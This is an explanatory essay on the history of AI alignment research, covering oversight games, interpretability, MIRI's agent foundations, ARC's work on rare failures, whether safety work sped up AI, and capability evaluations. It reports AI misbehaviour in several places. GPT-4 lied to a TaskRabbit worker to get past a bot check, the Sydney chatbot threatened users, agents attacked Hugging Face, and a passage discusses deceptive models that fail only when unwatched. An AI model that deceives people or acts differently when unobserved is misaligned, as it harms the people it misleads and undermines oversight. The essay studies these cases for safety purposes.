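|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

They also studied chains, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 70% of the time both work only 49% of the time. The best number of steps for a given game can be calculated, but even then the chance of success falls as the final system gets stronger.

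These percentages come from simplified games and aren't the odds of controlling a superintelligence. A real overseer can inspect a system many times, limit its access or refuse to use it. Still, the spread from 9% to 52% suggests that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal. People already depend on AI help they can't fully check, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

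### Looking inside the network

All of these methods evaluate a model by its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing. Their findings, too, will be most useful if AGI is built from networks similar to today's. This research also began before GPT-3, with image classifiers in which Chris Olah and others found units that detect curves or dogs' heads.

Language models gave interpretability research a new subject. In 2022 Anthropic researchers traced part of few-shot learning to "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In 2024 they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, using scaling laws to plan the training of the tool that found them. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model claimed to be the bridge. This showed that features influence behaviour,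 but finding millions of them is far from enough to establish that a model isn't deceiving anyone. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that the same kind of tool was worse than a much simpler classifier at spotting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and gave work on such tools lower priority.

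## What became of agent foundations

The theorists at MIRI had never expected experiments on existing systems to be enough. In 2017 they started a second research programme alongside agent foundations and kept most of it secret. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explained that MIRI wanted a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce a loss. The replacement was meant to apply as broadly but produce systems that people could understand. Soares thought that an AGI built on the same principles as the systems of the time would be too opaque to align, however robust researchers made it.

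The work involved writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test theoretical ideas. Soares warned that the software would not do practical tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon. The goal was what he called deconfusion, the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a child may wonder what happens to "8 plus infinity equals infinity" if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 would have been just as confused, but a student today can learn the concepts that resolve the puzzle. Soares thought that ideas like "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

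In November 2018, fourteen months before OpenAI's first scaling-law paper, he gave several reasons for starting the programme. MIRI had more money than before and some new ideas that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could help with. He also thought MIRI needed to move quickly because many of his colleagues were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress".

### A failure that came before the scaling argument

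Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares couldn't say whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, so money was not the obstacle. GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier and may have influenced their sense of how much time was left, but the statement mentions neither it nor scaling.

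Some readers took this to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, but MIRI described two pieces of theory in that field as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose list of hypotheses may not include the true one. Any real agent is in that position, because it is much smaller than the world it reasons about.

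Yudkowsky brought up scaling in September 2021, when he answered questions from a group of invited people, most of them anonymous. MIRI published the log that November, along with longer debates between its researchers and Ngo, Christiano, Cotra and others. Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more compute. He didn't think GPT-3 itself would scale to AGI, and expected something more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games. But he now found it easier to imagine AI reaching human level through scaling alone, before it began to improve itself.

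When asked why he was so gloomy, Yudkowsky cited the technical difficulty of alignment. He thought most work in the field was fake, pointless or predictable. He doubted that public fear would delay AI research by more than a couple of years, and thought officials might use the fear to justify a government race to build AGI first.

His essay "Death with Dignity" followed on April 1, 2022. According to a reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the essay argues that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. It concludes that people should try to increase the log odds of survival, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. On this scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, so even someone close to despair has a reason to keep working. The reply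 mainly criticises the slogan as depressing and likely to make people less effective.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the title was an April Fool's joke but the pessimism was real, though it wasn't unanimous. In a survey he ran a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at between 66% and 98%. Later in 2022 he wrote that MIRI's research had produced results, but too slowly for the time its leaders thought they had.

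### The end of the team

In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities. In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) attributed the change mainly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made it seem more plausible that developers could build AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms, a view close to the scaling hypothesis. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers gave their timelines, and the median was nine years.

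The other, more hopeful reason was that after ChatGPT came out, politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened one Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it now aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky had doubted a similar approach in 2021.

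Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that rapid AI progress had made Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in time.

A reader asked MIRI (2024) why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't support the research that a pause would make time for. Bensinger replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he was glad the work existed. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. More time alone might therefore not have won back their support.

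Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in the same update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work, and thought MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help it develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

Scaling probably contributed more to the end of the team in 2024 than to the failure of the secret programme in 2020. Slow progress also contributed in 2024, since theoretical work that was producing results quickly would have been worth continuing even under short timelines.

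The researchers had trouble finding new jobs and funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month, and that the decision process and then job and grant applications had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a page where people could fund him directly. Supporters created a network called AFFINE to raise money for several former MIRI researchers, but one of them told readers of MIRI's newsletter that it had received only fairly small amounts. Most of the researchers were still applying for grants individually.

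### The case against more theory

Theory of this kind has tended to develop slowly, as Soares's own historical examples show. He pointed out that Michael Faraday had good intuitions about electromagnetism long before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations, and that Archimedes could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before it became a formal subject. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831 and Maxwell published his equations in the 1860s, a gap of about thirty years, which is more than three times the median timeline in MIRI's 2023 poll.

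The theory's relevance to neural networks is also unclear. An engineer can't use a theorem about an agent that acts only on proofs to decide which of a language model's billions of parameters to change. MIRI replied that it had never meant its results to be used so directly. Yudkowsky compared the work to discovering Newtonian mechanics before trying to land on the Moon. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but outside funders could hardly tell whether such work was progressing slowly or not at all. Soares admitted that the evidence for deconfusion consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. By contrast, researchers working on language models could publish a numerical result with each experiment, though they sometimes measured the wrong thing.

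### The case for it

Defenders of theory reply that experiments on weak models may not tell us how stronger ones will behave. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of a young AI trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special situations. The AI also learns general arithmetic, because so many tasks depend on it. Yudkowsky expected a much smarter version to realise that the answer was 4 even in those situations, since general rules extend to new cases better than a special exception does. Training a model not to manipulate people might likewise create only an exception to its general ability to find ways of reaching its goals. A smarter version could then rediscover manipulation in forms that people wouldn't recognise.

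One participant answered that a model would need much deeper corrections than that to be useful at all, and that developers would see signs of trouble first. Later evidence partly supports each side. The Inverse Scaling Prize found trends in small models that reversed in larger ones. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved in ways investigators could detect, before any model was superhuman. In any case, the limits of experiments don't show that theory would do better.

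The defenders also argue that nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean to succeed at alignment. Soares tried to state one small part of the problem. The chess computer Deep Blue would not take over the world however much compute it had, because it reasoned only about a chessboard. The danger seems to begin when a system reasons about the real world. Reasoning about the real world can't require a correct physical theory, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about their surroundings while believing that spirits filled the forest. Soares couldn't say why their picture of the forest counted as a model of reality and Deep Blue's picture of a chessboard didn't. If researchers can't define such terms, they may pass a test without knowing whether it measured the right thing.

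A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought it was too early to give up on finding the right concepts. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. In the late 1800s, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest existed. Einstein then dropped that assumption, and breakthroughs like his can look sudden from outside. This is a good argument for funding people with different starting points, but it relies on famous successes, and we have no comparable list of theorists who worked in obscurity and found nothing.

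Rapid AI progress could help the theorists. A commenter on MIRI's newsletter argued that agent foundations should be ready for a period when AI could assist with the research. AI's recent success with open mathematical problems makes that more plausible than it was in 2024. But most of those problems had an exact statement, which alignment lacks. A computer can check a proof about "safe" agents, but someone has to decide whether the definition of "safe" captures what people care about.

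### Theory for trained networks

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo extends his criticism of Christiano's prosaic alignment to MIRI. He thinks both treated a theory of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. He suspects that Christiano went wrong by treating building an AGI and aligning it as consecutive steps, when developers are likely to apply alignment methods throughout the building process. Ngo adds that the term "prosaic AI alignment" helped spread the confusion, because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI by any method or aligning it using only prosaic methods. He is now excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that companies build without a theory of intelligence.

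When its replacement for gradient descent failed, MIRI could have tried to apply its theory to ordinary networks, but it had little interest in doing so because it considered them too opaque. Ngo's essay doesn't describe a method for overcoming that opacity, so his proposal depends on whether anyone can develop a theory that yields useful conclusions about trained networks.

In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth studies whether very different minds that learn about the same world will arrive at the same concepts. If they do, a network's concept of diamond might match ours, which would solve part of the puzzle that Soares posed in 2015. Researchers in singular learning theory, which builds on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, study which solutions training tends to find. They measure a solution's complexity by how freely the parameters can vary without raising the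 loss. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and co-workers used this measure to divide the training of a small language model into stages, including the formation of induction heads.

Christiano turned to theory after he left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does. Proving that a large network never misbehaves seems hopeless, because the proof would have to rule out every possible coincidence among its parameters, while testing the network on random inputs will miss rare failures. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a middle course based on the "presumption of independence", which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

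A small circuit with three random inputs, x, y and z, shows how this works. Each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

1. Detector A fires when x and y are both 1, and detector B fires when y and z are both 1. An alarm sounds when both detectors fire.
2. Each detector fires a quarter of the time. If they are unrelated, the alarm should sound with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
3. Someone then points out that both detectors depend on y. Whenever A has fired, y is already 1, so B needs only z to be 1, which happens half the time.
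4. The new estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is correct.

A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, but an estimate of this kind can change with each new connection. ARC wants a general procedure, G, that takes a quantity Y and a list of arguments π₁ to πₘ and returns a reasonable estimate:

G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ)

Such a procedure should obey basic rules. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not find a procedure that met all their requirements, and left open whether one exists.

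If it does, it could help with failures that are too rare to find by testing. Suppose a model does something disastrous only when ten unrelated conditions hold at once, each of them true a tenth of the time. The probability is 10⁻¹⁰, so a million random tests would almost certainly find nothing, but over a trillion uses the model would fail about 100 times. Multiplying the ten frequencies gives the right probability without anyone having to observe a failure. But the calculation is badly wrong if all ten conditions depend on one thing, such as whether the model believes that anyone is watching, because the disaster could then happen a tenth of the time. An explanation of the model would be valuable for safety only if it included that connection, which would matter most in a deceptive model.

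Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested an early version of the idea in 2024. They estimated how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce particular tokens whose probabilities were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. One approach extrapolated to these rare cases from the pattern of activity inside the network, and it beat plain random testing. But the most accurate approach was a more sophisticated form of testing, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token and then corrected for having favored those inputs.

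In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match because it works on any network, although making it ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many samples. ARC had made the most progress with untrained networks, whose parameters were random, but training creates the connections that researchers have to find to explain a network. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of small trained networks and invited other researchers to help explain them. Each had fewer than 1,500 parameters, while GPT-3 has more than 100 million times as many.

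Ngo has a different concern about Christiano's current work on such explanations. In *What just happened?* he says he is "somewhat worried" it could end up like RLHF, which began with a theoretical argument about safety and became a way to improve products, though he hasn't studied the new work closely.

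## Why safety researchers built large models, and the charge that this sped up AI

Ngo fears another RLHF because he thinks people who were trying to make AI safe helped start the race they were worried about. They were in a position to do so. Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, guided the scaling-law project and then led the training of GPT-3. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who were looking for ways to supervise AI systems smarter than people, led OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback.

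Safety researchers were interested in language models before OpenAI had fitted its scaling laws. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls trying human feedback on a small language model with Alec Radford in mid-2017, but the results were too weak to justify scaling up. Irving's team also struggled to make language models obey instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger", according to his account in Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in *What just happened?* Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model people could give feedback to and talk with about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, and Ngo says Christiano told him he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

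### The case for working at the frontier

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and other former colleagues. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. More compute makes models predictably more capable. Anthropic expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.
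2. This will probably happen even if careful people would rather it went slowly, so they should prepare for it.
3. Safety research needs large models. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, methods such as debate don't work on small models, and nobody can show that large models are dangerous without having one.
4. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough for interpretability or for experiments with training.
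5. A company that builds its own models can put safety research into practice quickly. If the research also makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to copy it.

The third step has held up well. Anthropic's own experiments found that alignment training hurt small models and helped large ones, and Christiano admits that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about 100 times smaller than the methods turned out to need. This is a reason to have large models, but they don't have to be the newest ones. Anthropic answered that careful researchers would get much less done if they only ever worked far behind the frontier, but it didn't say how far behind would be too far.

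The argument depends most on its second step, which has the least support. Trends in compute result from decisions by a few companies, and Anthropic was about to become one of them. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Andy Matuschak complains that it never discusses the strong incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would have to accelerate, or how other laboratories would respond to the company.

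Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off. It said that it generally didn't publish research that only made models more capable, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude came out only after ChatGPT. Some commenters on Ngo's essay now regret this restraint, because an earlier release might have given Anthropic the public influence that OpenAI gained.

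The restraint didn't last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post, alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that it then advanced the frontier with Claude 3 Opus and later models. *Core views* contains no such promise, so the allegation depends on what people remember from private conversations.

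### DeepMind and EleutherAI

At DeepMind, the few people who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents in simulated worlds, and the company took little notice of GPT-1 or GPT-2. According to Mallaby, Irving changed that when he moved there from OpenAI. He warned his new colleagues that a race had begun and rewrote for them his OpenAI paper "Language Is Enough", which argued that text already contains much of what people know about the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher. Irving later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback.

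This version relies on Mallaby's book and on Ngo's memories of working at DeepMind, and it gives one man a lot of the credit. Other teams at Google were already building large language models, so DeepMind would probably not have ignored GPT-3 for long.

Ngo also recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. He thinks it significant that safety researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them. His complaint is reasonable, though the RLHF of 2022 adjusted models only lightly compared with the reinforcement learning that companies have added since 2024.

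EleutherAI also wanted capable models for safety research, but thought everybody should have them. Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started it in July 2020 as a volunteer group on a chat server, hoping to build an open copy of GPT-3. The group released a model with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Leahy argued at the time that most of the harm had come from OpenAI's publication of the GPT-3 paper, because the hard part was knowing that such a model would work. Rich organisations could copy GPT-3 anyway, so an open model would mostly help people who lacked both wealth and a job at a large laboratory, and who needed the parameters to study how a model works.

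Researchers used EleutherAI's models for safety research, especially interpretability. The models were never close to the frontier, which is some evidence that useful safety research doesn't require frontier models. But nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and Leahy later became a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence.

### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers argued that faster progress now could be good for safety because it would reduce the overhang, meaning the progress that developers could make quickly but haven't made yet. If companies hold back from training large models while chips get cheaper and investors get richer, someone can later scale up all at once. Yudkowsky and Hanson had discussed the idea in 2008 as a background consideration, and it was later used as an argument for moving faster. Christiano wrote that he would much rather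 transformative AI require a training run costing $10 billion than one costing $1 billion, since spending would then have less room to rise suddenly. He thought most of the effective safety work would happen when models were nearly dangerous, so it was important for that period to last.

To illustrate the argument's assumptions with invented numbers, suppose that dangerous AI takes 10,000 times as much compute as today's largest model, and that safety research is most useful during the final hundredfold increase before that point.

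| | Useful period begins | Dangerous AI arrives | Length of useful period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, compute grows 4-fold a year | Year 3.3 | Year 6.6 | 3.3 years |
| Wait three years, then compute grows 10-fold a year | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
| Start now, and the excitement makes compute grow 10-fold a year | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |

The first two rows show that waiting delays the danger by less than five months and loses more than a year of useful research time. But if starting early itself sets off the boom, as in the third row, it brings the danger forward by three years with no benefit.

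Ngo thinks this is what happened. He writes that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also complains that people defended speeding up whichever input they were working on and assumed that something else would hold progress back. Together they argued for speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness, which left little except the supply of chips to slow progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress would reduce a compute overhang, but Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for chip factories.

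Cheaper hardware alone would not have created much of an overhang. At the rate Cotra assumed, a dollar buys about three times as much computation after four years, while the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown by more than that in a single year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, which the boom drives. Defenders can still reply that if the boom had started later, spending would have grown just as fast and bought better chips.

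Ngo thinks the chance of a software-only singularity finally defeats the overhang argument, because progress might then run away without any new hardware. A commenter under his essay disagrees, arguing that even that kind of takeoff would be slower on fewer computers, which is a reason to want it early. Another commenter replies that it now looks likely to arrive just as investment in hardware grows fastest, so attempts to use up the overhang were about as badly timed as they could be. I think the argument was reasonable on the assumption that AI companies would not greatly change the supply of money and chips, but they did.

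### The charge

Ngo objects to the overall course of events, though each step had a safety rationale. By his account, safety-minded researchers scaled up language models at OpenAI, pushed DeepMind to do the same and then founded a third competitor. He says that for its first paper, on aligning a general language assistant, Anthropic had to invent the assistant to have something to align. In the comments, a researcher who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, adds that about half of the benchmarks the team tested were highly correlated with general capability, so a company could improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model.

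His sharpest point is that the people who said somebody else would have built these systems anyway were largely talking about one another. In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a chatbot trained with human feedback, and people who said they cared about alignment had been heavily involved in all three.

But chatbots were coming even without the safety researchers. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, and some of its creators left to start Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. The transformer came from mainstream language researchers at Google, and Christiano notes that Radford's first GPT model had nothing to do with alignment. It is harder to say when the public would have paid attention to a chatbot, because Google mostly limited access to LaMDA.

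It is also unclear whether the scaling papers set off the race. *Just Pivot to AI*, an earlier essay, argues that it was unethical to do anything that might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis while few believed it. Yet it also says that Meta's researchers weren't convinced until ChatGPT, almost three years after the first paper. Ngo originally cited the paper as something Amodei was unwilling to hold back. He retracted this after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had delayed publication by about six months and another reported hearing, from a source they considered well placed, that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

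### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, it grew out of WebGPT, a project led by John Schulman that taught GPT models to browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that WebGPT was alignment work because a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several safety researchers joined the project. A researcher on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo's understanding that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code is based on his own memory and that of this unnamed colleague. Another former member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team says in the comments that he argued against the honesty rationale at the time.

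OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, but people disagree about whether ChatGPT would have caught on without it. Two months after the launch, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought it was much better than imitation at stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner, a problem that had ruined earlier chatbots.

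The evidence is mixed:

- Ngo cites people's preference for the small InstructGPT over the full-size GPT-3, but that GPT-3 had not learned from demonstrations, so the result can't separate RLHF from imitation.
- OpenAI trained one GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. The successor may also have had better training data, which would make the effect of RLHF smaller still.
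- In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted users. Habryka took it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF and called it "economically unviable". That Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was a guess by Gwern, though, and Ngo states it as fact. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not.

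The timing of text-davinci-003 seems to me the most informative fact. OpenAI released it to developers a few days before ChatGPT, and it was also trained with RLHF, but it caused far less excitement. ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. RLHF made ChatGPT better and probably made OpenAI more willing to release it to the public, but the record doesn't show that a chatbot trained by imitation would have failed.

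### How much sooner?

Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka put the effect of ChatGPT at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and thought most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Once this was clear, Christiano said he could probably accept the estimate.

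They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, timelines would have been 1 to 4 weeks longer. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and that ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. He also worried that two such large companies would make AI harder to regulate.

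Both men made these guesses in early 2023, before most of the investment had happened. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who is mostly sceptical of his argument, estimates that the entire safety community sped up AI by at most two to four years. That estimate covers far more than RLHF, so it doesn't contradict Christiano. In the same exchange with Habryka, Christiano said that the better argument against the safety researchers was about their role in training large language models at all. If the charge is mainly about GPT-3 and the companies that followed it, knowing how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT won't settle it.

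### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the most detailed replies. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more profitable, but thinks any successful alignment research would, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment failures. He also wants the benefits counted. For example, current models write out much of their reasoning in readable language, and they mostly don't do the damage they could. He defends starting with RLHF because without it, researchers couldn't have told whether debate added anything. Ngo replies that much of the good news was luck.

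However, Marks concedes that accelerating a preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be the best way for someone to improve the world. He recommends independent evaluators, government institutes and safety teams instead.

I think another commenter makes the best argument on Ngo's side. Companies have their own reasons to fix faults that customers notice. When safety researchers fix them early, the next model arrives sooner, and everyone has less time to work on the faults that customers don't notice. The argument doesn't apply to all safety research, but it fits RLHF well. Even Christiano expected companies to adopt RLHF eventually without his help.

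Refusing to contribute also has drawbacks. Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 his research group in Prague listed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to think before answering. The group published none of them, went back to theory, and for some years had trouble keeping staff and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he writes. A researcher who had urged EleutherAI not to publicise a similar trick, chain-of-thought prompting, isn't sure that keeping quiet made any difference.

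Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power, and that arguments about what would have happened otherwise are flexible enough to justify almost any prestigious job. This is hard to test because a good argument and a rationalisation can look the same from outside. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of this kind of work, had praised OpenAI's second paper on summaries for measuring what happens when training optimises too hard for an imperfect reward. Ngo said this shifted him slightly towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

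People are now having the same argument about AI systems that do alignment research. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building them among the old mistakes the field is repeating, because a system that is good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more capable. Marks thinks there is some chance that each generation of models can help make the next one safe, and that even small safety improvements to the next models therefore matter a good deal.

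Christiano has returned to OpenAI in a different role, and in September 2026 he published a *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and the foundation's board has a safety and security committee. Christiano now wants a pause, and the board is one of the few bodies that could order one at a leading company. A critic who had also worked at OpenAI responded that affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave "in low-integrity ways".

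## Capability tests and compute thresholds

With a scaling law, a company could estimate before training how well a larger model would predict text, but not what the model would be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that this combination was risky. Companies would build large models quickly because predictable improvement made them a safer investment, but nobody could say in advance what harm the models might do. The paper came from Anthropic, and Amodei and Kaplan were among its authors.

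"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) argues that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its specific abilities, just as a season's average weather is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but the full model scored 60%. A harmful ability could appear just as suddenly, even if a safety team had tested every smaller model and found nothing. It could also go unnoticed in a finished model until a user entered the right prompt. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

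### How sudden are the jumps?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collected dozens of examples. One was telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had done no better than chance at this, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and used about eight times as much training compute, did better than chance. Some techniques also worked only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped with mathematics problems only if the model had been trained with more than about 10²³ operations, so experiments on smaller models would have made the technique seem useless.

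Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. The loss on each token is −log p, so p rises smoothly as the loss falls smoothly. Suppose also that the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

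| Relative model size | Loss per token | p | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions that gives no credit for partly correct answers, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next smallest about two. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the number of wrong tokens had been falling all along.

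Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits in multiplication and addition problems, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-bench tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, both all-or-nothing.

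Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six tasks, small models became more likely to give the right answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed close to chance. But this didn't help the team predict at what size the scores would rise.

Some jumps in performance remain under better scoring, so bad scoring can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used smooth measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct choice, on MMLU and a Chinese exam. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks trained on addition from different random starting points. Even under a continuous measure of error, the networks fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, though networks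 this small may not behave like GPT-4.

The scoring objection is only partly reassuring for safety, because all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A ten-step recipe for a nerve agent fails if one step is wrong, so the danger rises as steeply as the last column of the table. Giving partial credit by counting wrong steps would warn testers of the danger in advance, but only for abilities someone had thought to test.

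### Testing for danger

Testing for such abilities became a research field around 2022, when Christiano's Alignment Research Center set up a team called ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether early versions could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money, and found that they couldn't. In one exercise, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out. ARC Evals became independent in late 2023 under the name METR.

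Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

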